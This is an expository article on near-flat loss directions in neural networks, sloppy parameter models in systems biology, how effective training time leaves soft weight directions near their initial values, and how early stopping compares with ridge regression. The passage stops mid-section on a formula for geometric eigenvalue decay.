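# Near-flat directions and finite training time in neural networks

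## Curvature, flat directions and training time

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the weights can move a long way in certain directions with almost no increase in the error on those examples. Physicists and biologists know the same pattern from models with many poorly constrained constants, which they call sloppy models. Because the training examples only loosely constrain the weights along these directions, something else must account for where the weights end up, and researchers disagree about what. The disagreement matters because two networks that fit the training examples equally well but differ along these directions can give different answers to other kinds of input.

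### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A direction in this weight space specifies the fixed proportions in which the weights change together, and it usually involves very many of them.

The loss assigns one number to every point of the space. Grosse calls it the cost in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of his course notes on the dynamics of neural network training, and defines it as a penalty for wrong outputs, averaged over the training examples. The penalty may be the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. For a network that assigns probabilities to categories, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct category.

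Gradient descent lowers the loss. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the step size. The gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The batches add noise that becomes important later, but the basic result on training time holds without it.

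### Two matrices that measure curvature

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix H. A small displacement δ from the minimum raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions that contribute independently to this increase, and each eigenvalue h is the curvature along its eigenvector. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½hs². *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) compares the eigenvalues to the stiffnesses of springs that hold the parameters at their best setting. In a stiff direction with h = 1, a displacement of one unit raises the loss by 0.5. With h = 0.0001, the same displacement raises it by 0.00005, and the weights would have to move 100 units to raise it by 0.5.

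The Fisher information matrix measures something slightly different, namely how much the model's predictions change when its weights change. It does so by treating the predictions as probabilities and averaging over a set of inputs. For the usual kinds of loss it makes no use of the correct answers. Its link with the Hessian is easiest to see for a single weight w, one output f(w), a correct answer y and the squared-error penalty ½(f − y)². Differentiating twice gives

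(f′)² + (f − y) f″

The left-hand term, the Fisher part, depends only on how fast the output changes with the weight. The remainder has the error f − y as a factor, so it vanishes when the fit is perfect. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, give the general version for squared error and for the logarithmic loss used with classifiers, and note that the remainder is small near minima. In a well-fitted network, a direction that hardly changes the training loss therefore also hardly changes the predictions on the training inputs, though it may still change predictions on other inputs.

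Most directions in a typical network are of this sort. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier measurements showing that an overwhelming number of both matrices' eigenvalues are vanishingly small.

### Exactly flat and near-flat

A very small eigenvalue can have more than one cause. One is a function-preserving symmetry, a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same on every possible input. For example, a ReLU unit passes a positive input on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so doubling every weight leading into the unit and halving every weight leading out doesn't change the function the network computes. Rescaling the weights this way traces a curve along which the loss is constant, and the tangent to that curve is an exactly flat direction. The mathematician Daniel Murfet,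 interviewed in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), explains that standard theorems of Bayesian statistics fail for neural networks because different weights can give the same model.

A near-flat direction has positive curvature, but far less than the stiff directions, so the loss has only a shallow minimum along it. Kühn and Rosenow obtain such directions by starting from a network without ReLU, where the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the units in one layer, and then gradually introducing ReLU. The rescaling symmetries remain exact, while most of the other symmetries break and their directions acquire a small curvature. Bauer and colleagues also find soft directions beyond the true redundancies, in both biological systems and artificial networks.

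An eigenvalue of zero does not prove that a weight can move freely without changing the loss. The function w⁴, for example, has zero curvature at its minimum but rises on both sides. Numerical estimates of an eigenvalue also have finite precision, so a curvature of zero is hard to distinguish from one of a billionth. Whether that difference affects a trained network depends on how long training lasts.

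### How fast the weights settle along one direction

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic near its minimum. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, the opening chapter of the same notes, solves this case completely. Gradient descent behaves the same way if one rotates the coordinate axes, so one may choose the eigenvectors of the Hessian as axes, and each coordinate then evolves without regard to the others. Along one of them, with curvature h and minimum at w*, the loss is

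L(w) = L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²

and its slope is h(w − w*). One step of gradient descent therefore takes w to w − ηh(w − w*). Subtracting w* from both sides gives a rule for the gap between the weight and its best value:

new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap

After T steps the gap has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηh)ᵀ, with T here an exponent. When ηh is small, 1 − ηh is very nearly exp(−ηh), so the fraction of the initial gap that remains is about

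exp(−ηhT)

The learning rate η and the number of steps T affect the result only through their product ηT. If the learning rate changes during training, as it usually does, the factors for the separate steps multiply, so their exponents add and the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηT. This sum is the effective training time. The relaxation time of a direction with curvature h is 1/h. The weight has closed 63% of its gap after an effective training time of 1/h, and 95% after 3/h.

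For example, the weight might start one unit from its best value and train for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which gives an effective training time of 100.

| Curvature h | Relaxation time 1/h | Steps to relax at η = 0.001 | Share of the gap left after 100,000 steps | Excess loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | almost none (about 10⁻⁴³) | almost none |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100,000 | 37% | 0.00068 |
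| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.000049 |

The parameters converged long ago along the high-curvature direction. They are partway to convergence along the middle direction and have barely moved along the lowest-curvature one, which would need a hundred times as many steps to get as far as the middle one.

The last column explains why nobody would notice from the loss. The excess loss along a direction is ½h times the square of the remaining gap, so it decays as exp(−2ηhT), but it also begins small when h is small. The softest direction keeps nearly all of its gap and yet contributes about a fourteenth as much excess loss as the middle one. After an effective training time of 100, a direction that started one unit from its minimum can hold at most about 0.0009 of excess loss, whatever its curvature. A loss curve that has levelled off is therefore compatible with a large number of weight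 combinations that have hardly moved. (The contributions do add up: 100,000 directions like the softest one would together hold about 4.9, which nobody could overlook. The argument works for directions that are individually cheap and jointly still cheap.)

For an exactly flat direction, h is zero, the factor 1 − ηh is one, and the weight never moves. Grosse shows that gradient descent on a quadratic loss with many minima ends at the minimum closest to the starting weights, which is the one where the exactly flat coordinates keep their initial values. A near-flat coordinate stays near its initial value for a while. At an effective training time of 100, 99% of the gap is left when h = 0.0001, compared with 100% for an exactly flat direction, and the difference is much smaller at lower curvatures. With enough training, the gap in the near-flat directions shrinks towards zero while the gap in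 the exactly flat ones stays at 100%. The time this takes depends on the smallest curvatures.

Several things limit how well these numbers apply to a real network. The stiffest direction caps the learning rate, because once η exceeds 2/h for the largest h, the weight overshoots by more at each step and diverges. Raising η therefore increases effective training time only up to that cap, though the example above stays far below it. Momentum, in which each step also includes a decaying sum of earlier gradients, speeds up the slow directions. The equations in *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, imply that a momentum setting of 0.9 makes them move about ten times as fast. That would take the direction at h = 0.01 almost all the way to its minimum, but the one at h = 0.0001 would still have 90% of its gap left. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each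 weight separately, which breaks the rotation argument, so the formula does not apply to them as it stands. Finally, the loss of a neural network is quadratic only close to a minimum. Early in training the curvatures change, and a direction that is soft at the end may have been stiff for the first thousand steps.

### Why a flat direction can matter on new inputs

The loss, Hessian and Fisher information matrix used so far are all averages over the training inputs. A direction is flat in this sense if moving along it leaves the outputs on those inputs nearly unchanged. The same movement can change the outputs more on inputs drawn from a different distribution.

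In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of input features. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the curvature along each weight is the variance of its feature over the training set. Suppose a sensor reading has a variance of only 0.0001 during training, which means a typical deviation of 0.01. Its weight then has a curvature of 0.0001 and, in the example above, finishes training with 99% of its initial gap. Gradient descent barely corrects the weight because the gap shifts the output on a training input by only about a hundredth of the gap's size. If the sensor later deviates by a full unit, the same gap shifts the output 100 times as far, and the resulting squared error is 10,000 times as large.

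A function-preserving symmetry carries no such risk, since by definition it also leaves the output unchanged on new inputs. So it matters how many flat directions are of each kind, and Kühn and Rosenow counted them in one small case. They trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten categories. Then they made a copy without the ReLU rule and removed all input variation outside the 100 most variable directions. The copy has 409,980 flat directions and 900 stiff ones. Of the flat directions, 383,232, or more than 93%, leave the function unchanged on every input. The other 26,748 change it only in response to the input variation that was removed. These directions could matter on new images, and they outnumber the stiff ones by almost thirty to one. The count holds for the simplified copy; in the actual ReLU network, many of the 383,232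 preserve the function only approximately.

Longer training does not always help on new inputs. Grosse points out that low-curvature directions may be unimportant for a given model, or that settling along them may amount to overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the training data. In linear regression, random errors in the training answers shift the minimum along a direction of curvature h by an amount proportional to 1/√h, so the shift is a hundred times larger at h = 0.0001 than at h = 1. Training until the weights reach the minimum along a low-curvature direction may therefore fit noise. *Why Momentum Really Works* uses this to explain early stopping, the practice of halting training before the loss reaches its lowest value, which leaves the weights near their starting point along the noisiest directions. This helps only if the starting point is closer to the true weights than the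 noisy minimum is.

### The question in dispute

Training quickly settles the weights along the stiff directions, at positions determined by the data, and this is not controversial. The dispute is about what determines where the weights end up along the other directions, where the training loss barely changes. That position can also affect the network's behavior.

One answer is that the starting weights and the stopping time determine where the weights end up along near-flat directions. Training ends before the weights have settled along these directions, so they remain close to where they began, and the effective training time determines how close. Mao and colleagues work this out for linear models, where the paths of training depend on the eigenvalues of the data, the scale of the initial weights and the number of steps. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog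 post by a self-described newcomer to that theory, applies a similar idea to large networks that stop well short of a minimum.

The other answer comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where different weights can give the same predictions. According to the theory, learning favors solutions around which the loss is more degenerate, as measured by the learning coefficient. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) extend this to stochastic gradient descent. They argue that late in training, if the weights reach a local steady state, their distribution is in effect a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives after the data are seen.

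## Weakly constrained parameters in physics and biology

The term "sloppy model" comes from research on living cells. A cell responds to a growth factor through a network of chemical reactions, and a model with an equation for each reaction needs a rate for each one. Biologists have measured few of these rates inside living cells, so modelers often fit all of them together to the available data, much as training fits the weights of a neural network. In the early 2000s, Kevin Brown and James Sethna, physicists at Cornell University, and their coworkers found that such a fit could give accurate predictions even when every rate remained very uncertain.

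### From one cell model to seventeen

In 2004, Brown, Hill and colleagues modeled how PC12 cells, a line of rat tumor cells, respond to two growth factors (*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*). One makes the cells multiply and the other turns them into nerve-like cells, though both act through the same protein, Erk. The model has 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters. The team fitted it to 68 data points from 14 time series. The loss was the sum of squared errors, with each error divided by the uncertainty of its measurement.

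The simplest example of weakly constrained parameters is a protein that binds to another at one rate and releases it at a second rate. If the data depend only on the ratio of the two rates, doubling both has no observable effect. The data therefore constrain the ratio, which is called stiff, but not the product, which is called soft. In the full model, the stiff and soft directions usually mix many rates. Brown and colleagues computed the Hessian with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so a step along a direction multiplies some rates and divides others. They found that about 80% of the directions were soft, meaning that the combination of rates could vary by more than a factor of ten while the model still fitted the data, and they named this property sloppiness.

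The sloppiness persisted when the researchers replaced the real measurements with abundant, perfect data generated by the model itself, so it was not simply due to too little data. The original fit had to determine 59 numbers (the 48 rates and 11 scaling factors for the measurements) from 68 data points.

Three years later, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 published models of daily rhythms, metabolism, signaling and other processes (*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*). The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they treated the published parameter values as correct and measured how much the simulated concentrations of all the molecules changed when the parameters moved away from those values.

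In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, the parameters in these models can move more than a thousand times as far in the softest direction as in the stiffest for the same rise in loss. The eigenvalues were also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, like 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, so no gap separates the parameter combinations that matter from those that don't.

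Seventeen models, most of them from one public database, are not enough to establish a law, and "universal" in the title of the paper by Gutenkunst and colleagues is partly a technical term. Physicists use it for a common property with a deep shared cause, and the paper notes that universality in this sense does not require every model to have the property. Some models are clearly not sloppy. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, by Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, includes one such case, in which fitting a plane to a cloud of random points gives eigenvalues of similar size. Its sloppy examples include a quantum-mechanical wave function and a mixture of radioactive elements.

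### Why many parameter sets fit equally well

The radioactive mixture is simple enough to work out by hand. Take equal amounts of two elements with decay rates γ₁ and γ₂. Their combined signal over time is

y(t) = exp(−γ₁t) + exp(−γ₂t)

Suppose one measures the signal at times spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and takes the logarithms of the rates as parameters. Waterfall and colleagues give the Hessian for this case. Apart from a constant factor, its entry for rates i and j is

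γᵢγⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)²

With two elements, both diagonal entries are ¼, and the off-diagonal entry approaches ¼ as the rates approach each other. The two curvatures are ¼ plus the off-diagonal entry and ¼ minus it. The larger belongs to the stiff direction, which raises both rates by the same percentage, and the smaller belongs to the soft direction, which raises one rate and lowers the other.

| Faster rate ÷ slower rate | Curvature, both rates up | Curvature, one up and one down | Stiff ÷ soft |
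|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.028 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.00057 | 881 |

Suppose two elements decay at rates of 1 and 1.1, and their combined signal starts at 2. Raising both rates by 5% changes the signal by up to 0.036. Moving both to 1.05, which raises one by 5% and lowers the other by about 5%, changes it by at most 0.0012, about thirty times less, because the slower decay of one element nearly offsets the faster decay of the other. A measurement error of 1% would hide this smaller change.

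With more radioactive elements, there are more ways for changes in some parameters to offset changes in others. Waterfall and colleagues computed the Hessian for twelve common radioactive isotopes with half-lives under 100 days. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest. The model is exactly right and the data are complete, so neither a wrong equation nor a missing measurement can explain this wide range.

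Waterfall and colleagues also offer a reason for the even spacing. They assume that the parameters play interchangeable roles, as the decay rates do, and that all lie within a small distance ε of a common value. The data then depend most strongly on the average of the parameters, less on their spread, less again on the asymmetry of the spread, and so on, with each effect weaker than the last by a factor of about ε. The eigenvalues scale as the square of these effects, so each is about ε² times the one before. The derivation rests on a conjecture about matrices that they checked numerically but did not prove. Real models also don't treat all their parameters alike, so Waterfall and colleagues suggest that these models contain several groups of nearly interchangeable parameters.

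### Hyper-ribbons

Eigenvalues describe a model only near one set of parameter values. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009) instead studied all the predictions a model can make, in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* If a model predicts a quantity at M different times, its M outputs are the coordinates of a point in M-dimensional space. Varying the parameters over their whole range moves this point through the set of possible predictions, called the model manifold. They found that this set is long in one direction and progressively narrower in each of many others. This shape is called a hyper-ribbon because an ordinary ribbon is longer than it is wide and wider than it is thick.

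The explanation starts from smoothness. Let f(t) be the model's output at time t, and let R be the time scale over which its behavior changes, so that the nth coefficient of its Taylor series, f⁽ⁿ⁾/n!, is no larger than about 1/Rⁿ. Suppose the data have fixed the output at n times t₁, …, tₙ. Exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through those n values. At any other time t₀, a standard theorem on interpolation gives the difference between the model and the polynomial as

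(t₀ − t₁)(t₀ − t₂)…(t₀ − tₙ) × f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n!

for some time ξ in the same interval. The last factor is at most about 1/Rⁿ. Fixing one more output therefore multiplies the room left at t₀ by about |t₀ − tₙ₊₁|/R, which is less than one if the times lie close together compared with R. If every measured time is 0.3R away from t₀, the room shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027, and after eight measurements to 0.00007. The successive widths of the set of predictions thus fall roughly geometrically, however many parameters the model has.

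This is an order-of-magnitude argument for a smooth function of one variable. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work that proves bounds of this kind for a wide class of least-squares models under explicit smoothness assumptions. Transtrum and colleagues expect exceptions, such as chaotic models and models in which the data measure each parameter separately.

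The widths can also be measured directly, as in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010). For a model built from eight exponential terms, the widths spanned about four orders of magnitude and closely followed the square roots of the local Hessian's eigenvalues. The same agreement held for a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. For the PC12 model, the eigenvalues correctly predicted the spacing of the widths but overestimated their size by several orders of magnitude.

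### Tight predictions from loose parameters

Brown and colleagues used their cell model to predict the result of an experiment they had not used to fit it. They expected that blocking the protein PI3K would turn the brief Erk response to one growth factor into a sustained one, and so turn the cells into nerve-like cells. They drew 704 independent parameter sets from those compatible with the data and simulated the blocked cell with each. Contrary to their expectation, the response consistently stayed brief in the simulations. It also stayed brief when the team blocked PI3K with a drug in real cells.

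Individual rates in this model were uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The prediction could still be tight because the errors in the rates were correlated: wherever one rate was too high, others compensated. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Along the eigenvectors of the Hessian it reads

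variance of the prediction = sum over directions of g²/h

where h is the curvature of the loss along a direction and g is the change in the prediction per unit step along it. A soft direction has a small h and so threatens to make its term large, but the term stays small if g is small enough.

If a model has one stiff direction with h = 1 and one soft direction with h = 0.0001, the data leave an uncertainty of 1 unit along the stiff direction and 100 units along the soft one. A prediction with g = 1 along the stiff direction and g = 0.001 along the soft one has a variance of 1 + 0.01, so the soft direction adds almost nothing. If a new experiment raises the soft g to 0.5, the soft term becomes 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 and the uncertainty of the prediction rises from about 1 to about 50, which can't be foreseen from the fit to the old data.

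Such an experiment is possible with the radioactive mixture. Measurements of the mixture barely distinguish rates of 1 and 1.1 from two rates of 1.05. If a chemist separates the elements and measures the slower one alone, the two hypotheses' predictions differ by 0.018 after one unit of time, about fifteen times their largest difference in the mixture. The new measurement depends on the difference between the rates, which the mixture data constrained only weakly.

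Measuring the parameters one at a time is a poor way to avoid the problem. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the PI3K prediction in their survey involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To match the precision of the collective fit, one would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. If one crucial rate remains uncertain over a 1,000-fold range, the prediction becomes useless even if the other 23 are known precisely, and this holds for about 18 of the 24 parameters. Each rate in this hypothetical case is better known than after the collective fit, but the remaining error lies along a single parameter, which is seldom a soft direction, and no other rate compensates for it.

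The variance formula can be unreliable because it treats the loss as quadratic and the prediction as linear in the parameters. Along a soft direction, the quadratic part of the loss is small, so higher-order terms may limit how far the parameters can move. For the activity of one protein in the PC12 model, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the formula greatly overstated the uncertainty compared with direct sampling of parameter sets. The formula can also understate the uncertainty, which is worse for anyone relying on the prediction.

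### Identifiability, experimental design and choice of parameters

Some systems biologists think the idea of sloppiness has done harm, because modelers cite it as a reason to give up on estimating parameters. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, distinguish sloppiness from lack of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data, continuous in time and free of noise, would determine its value. It is locally identifiable if such data would distinguish its value from nearby ones. The two decay rates are locally identifiable because any small change to them alters the signal, even though exchanging them does not. Chis and colleagues examined six sloppy models, including the PC12 model with all its concentrations observable, and found that all six were at least locally identifiable.

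They are right about the distinction, which is the same as the one between near-flat and exactly flat directions. Sloppiness concerns the ratio of the eigenvalues, so the data can determine every parameter of a sloppy model well if even the smallest eigenvalue is large compared with the noise. According to the survey, however, ordinary experiments do not reach this point. The precision of an estimate improves only with the square root of the amount of data, so a direction with a millionth of the curvature needs a million times as many measurements to reach the same precision. In the survey's idealized test, with 100 data points per parameter and 10% error on each, most models still had many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%.

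Another objection is that the experiment produces the sloppiness. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz, 2014) uses artificial tables of how strongly each of 100 measurements responds to each of 30 parameters. With independent random entries, the largest eigenvalue of the resulting Hessian was about 10 times the smallest. When neighboring time points responded alike, as they do when a slow process is sampled often, the ratio rose to more than 10,000. The paper also reports a set of experiments that removed the sloppiness from a benchmark model. It notes that the survey averaged over continuous time, which is the densest sampling possible.

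Gutenkunst and colleagues had already conceded that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove it. They argued that biologists can seldom do such experiments. The test with perfect data rules out a shortage of data as the cause of sloppiness, but the cause could still be that the data are too similar. For a neural network, the training inputs correspond to the experiment.

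The spectrum also depends on the choice of parameters. Waterfall and colleagues show this with polynomials on the interval from 0 to 1. If the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, the fit is extremely sloppy. With six coefficients, the stiffest curvature is about 15 million times the softest. Writing the same curves as sums of Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal, makes all the curvatures equal.

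Transtrum and colleagues accept that a change of parameters can give the Hessian at one point any set of positive eigenvalues. They reply that the widths of the hyper-ribbon are distances between predictions, so relabeling the parameters does not change them. Gutenkunst and colleagues add that the usual parameters are not arbitrary in biology, since mutations and drugs act on reaction rates and not on convenient mixtures of them. The argument about widths supports claims about the set of possible predictions, but claims about how far or how fast individual parameters move still require a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

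### What changes for neural networks

Gradient descent provides such a reason, because it takes its steps in the weights themselves. In the polynomial fit, the Legendre coefficients all converge at the same rate under gradient descent, while some of the ordinary coefficients converge millions of times more slowly than others, even though both versions can represent the same curves.

The fitting methods in the sloppy-model literature largely avoid this slowness. Modelers usually try to reach the actual minimum, with algorithms such as Levenberg–Marquardt that use the curvature to take much longer steps along soft directions. These algorithms can still fail, and in a test by Transtrum and colleagues, a standard version succeeded in only 33% of difficult fits to a sum of four exponentials, while an improved version succeeded in 65%. In this work an unfinished fit counts as a failure, whereas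 practitioners routinely stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum.

The procedure after the fit also differs. Brown and colleagues started from the best parameters they found and took a long random walk through parameter space, visiting each set in proportion to exp(−loss), which is equivalent to sampling the Bayesian posterior. They discarded the early part of the walk so that its starting point would not affect the results. They therefore report a range of values along a soft direction, whereas a single training run leaves the network at one value. The original theory identifies the parameter combinations that the data constrain only weakly. It did not need to include where an unfinished fit would leave them, so the stopping time is an addition to the theory.

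The hyper-ribbon argument also needs changing, because it relies on models that can produce only a limited range of smooth curves, whereas large networks can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues conclude that sloppiness in networks must come from the structure of the data and the training process.

If a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the relaxation times from the previous section imply that each tenfold increase in training time settles about the same number of additional directions. Suppose 48 directions have curvatures from 1 down to a millionth, about eight for every factor of ten. About 16 have settled after an effective training time of 100, about eight more by 1,000, and another eight or so by 10,000. Training has no natural end point until the flattest direction settles, which takes at least 500,000 steps of plain gradient descent, even at the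 largest stable learning rate.

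## The case that starting weights and stopping time decide

Because the curvatures are spread so evenly, training always stops when some directions have settled and others have barely begun to. On one view, the weights along the unsettled directions are still close to their random initial values because training ended too soon to move them far.

Gradient descent on a fixed dataset is deterministic, so the starting weights and the number of steps determine the final weights. The stronger claim is that, over many runs from different random starts, the final weights along a near-flat direction should be spread about as widely as the initial weights were. A longer run should mainly change the directions whose relaxation time is comparable with the length of training. If so, one could predict the final position along each direction from the initial weights, the data and the effective training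 time, without measuring how much low-loss volume surrounds it.

### Stopping as a filter

For a linear model with squared error, the one-direction formula extends to all directions without approximation. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, prove this for any data, any starting weights and any schedule of learning rates. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature h, training leaves the weight at

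final weight = r × initial weight + (1 − r) × fitted weight

The fitted weight is the value at which the loss is lowest. After an effective training time t, the fraction r of the initial gap between the weight and its fitted value that remains is about exp(−ht), where h is the curvature of the loss along a given direction. Each direction therefore has its own mixture of initial and fitted weight.

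The factor 1 − exp(−ht) acts like a filter in signal processing, and statisticians call it a spectral filter. It lets through nearly all of the data's correction along stiff directions and almost none along soft ones. It switches between the two fairly sharply around h = 1/t, rising from 5% to 95% as the curvature grows by a factor of about 60. The previous section's example has 48 directions, eight for each factor of ten in curvature, so about 14 fall inside this range when training stops partway. The rest are either almost fully fitted or almost where they started.

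### Comparison with ridge regression

Ridge regression, a standard way to avoid overfitting, adds a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and finds the exact minimum of the total. Like early stopping, it fits stiff directions and suppresses soft ones, and its filter is h/(h + λ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare ridge regression with early stopping at λ = 1/t. They assume gradient descent starts from zero and takes infinitely small steps. They also show that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a penalty that varies with the direction, equal to h/(exp(ht) − 1), which is given in the last column.

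| Curvature h | Share of correction, stopped at t = 100 | Share of correction, ridge with λ = 0.01 | Penalty that would reproduce stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 0.01 | 63% | 50% | 0.0058 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.00995 |

Early stopping and ridge regression give nearly the same result along soft directions. Along stiff directions, early stopping leaves the weight practically at its fitted value, while ridge leaves it 1% short.

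*Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (2026) offers an explanation for the match between λ and 1/t. Suppose a training run returns to its starting weights at random moments, on average once every t units of training time. The time s since the last reset then has an exponential distribution, and averaging the filter 1 − exp(−hs) over s gives exactly h/(h + 1/t), the ridge filter with λ = 1/t. Ridge is therefore equivalent to averaging over runs of random length instead of stopping a single run at a fixed time.

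The comparison still works when training starts from weights other than zero, provided that the ridge penalty applies to the distance from the starting weights. Such a penalty expresses a prior belief that the true weights lie near the start. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that stopping at time t gives exactly the best linear predictions under a model in which the signal along each direction is random, with a variance of exp(ht) − 1 relative to the noise. At t = 100, this variance is 1.7 for h = 0.01 and 0.01 for h = 0.0001, so stopping there amounts to assuming that the softest direction contains almost nothing to learn beyond the initial prediction. A stopped run can therefore agree with a Bayesian calculation in a linear model, and the choice between the two accounts depends on how nonlinear networks behave.

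How much accuracy does stopping cost compared with ridge? Let g be the distance between the starting weight and the true weight along a direction, σ² the variance of the errors in the training answers, and n the number of examples. The expected squared error of the stopped weight is

g² exp(−2ht) + (σ²/n) × (1 − exp(−ht))²/h

The first term comes from the part of the gap that training has not closed, and it never exceeds the corresponding term for ridge. The second comes from fitting noise. Since 1 − exp(−x) is at most 1.2985 times x/(1 + x), squaring this factor shows that the second term is at most 1.69 times its ridge counterpart. The total error of stopping at time t is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for every t and any set of input features. The same bound holds for prediction error at the training inputs, and for prediction error at new inputs when averaged over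 true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction.

Ali and colleagues show a tighter bound when both methods use their best settings. Early stopping's average error is then between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. It can't be lower than ridge's because the average weights all directions equally, and ridge is optimal in that case.

On individual problems, however, stopped gradient descent has an advantage over ridge. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, study every linear regression problem whose model is correct, under some technical conditions on the inputs. They find that stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while even optimally tuned ridge can be worse by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. A likely reason, judging by the filters, is that ridge needs a large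 λ to suppress noise in the soft directions, and the same λ leaves part of the gap along the stiff ones. Under stopping, that part decays exponentially. Plain gradient descent has no such advantage over its stochastic version. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the stochastic version can be worse by a power of the sample size, but they also construct problems on which plain gradient descent is worse by such a factor, even when it stops at the best time. When the curvatures decay fast and smoothly, as in a power law, plain gradient descent is never much worse than the stochastic version.

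These results concern accuracy, so they can't show where a network's weights end up. They do answer one objection to the view, which is that a procedure that leaves most directions unfitted should perform badly. In linear models, such a procedure performs about as well as a method designed for the purpose.

### When stopping early helps

The error formula also gives the best time to stop along each direction. With g = 1 and σ²/n = 0.01, the best time is about 5 for h = 1, 69 for h = 0.01 and 100 for h = 0.0001. Stopping near 70 gives close to the lowest possible error in all three directions. At that time, the direction with h = 0.0001 still has more than 99% of its initial gap and an expected squared error of about 1. Training until that direction settled would remove the gap but raise the error from noise to 100.

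However, Sonthalia and colleagues prove that stopping early brings no further benefit when the loss already includes a strong enough ridge penalty. Numerical calculations in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) show that the best stopping time can jump between two finite values. For one power-law spectrum, it appears to jump from infinity, meaning training should never stop, to a finite time.

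Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, locate the boundary exactly in one model. They study kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. A fraction ε of the training labels is random, and the others follow a simple linear rule. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁², which can learn the rule, and a remainder of strength μ⋆², which can fit individual labels. Stopping before convergence helps only if

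μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The right-hand side is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so stopping helps over a wider range of kernels when the labels are noisier. This boundary does not depend on the number of examples per input dimension or the scale of the initial weights. The gains on Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map for one kernel are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

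Their experiments with real networks weaken the case for early stopping. They trained networks on 5,600 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of automobiles labeled at random. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks made their best predictions only after they had memorized every random label, and early stopping brought them essentially no benefit.

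The experiment counts against the claim that deep networks generalize well because training stops early, but not directly against the weaker view that the stopping time fixes the weights along near-flat directions. Along directions that don't affect the network's answers on the test images, the weights may stay near their initial values or they may drift. The kernel model can't be used to tell which happens, because its remainder adds μ⋆² to every eigenvalue. No direction in the model relaxes more slowly than 1/μ⋆², so it has no extremely soft directions.

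### How far a run gets down the spectrum

Mao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a whole collection of training runs. Their linear model has more weights than training examples, and they assume that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix, which are also the nonzero curvatures of the loss, fall geometrically:

λᵢ = exp(−(i − 1)c)

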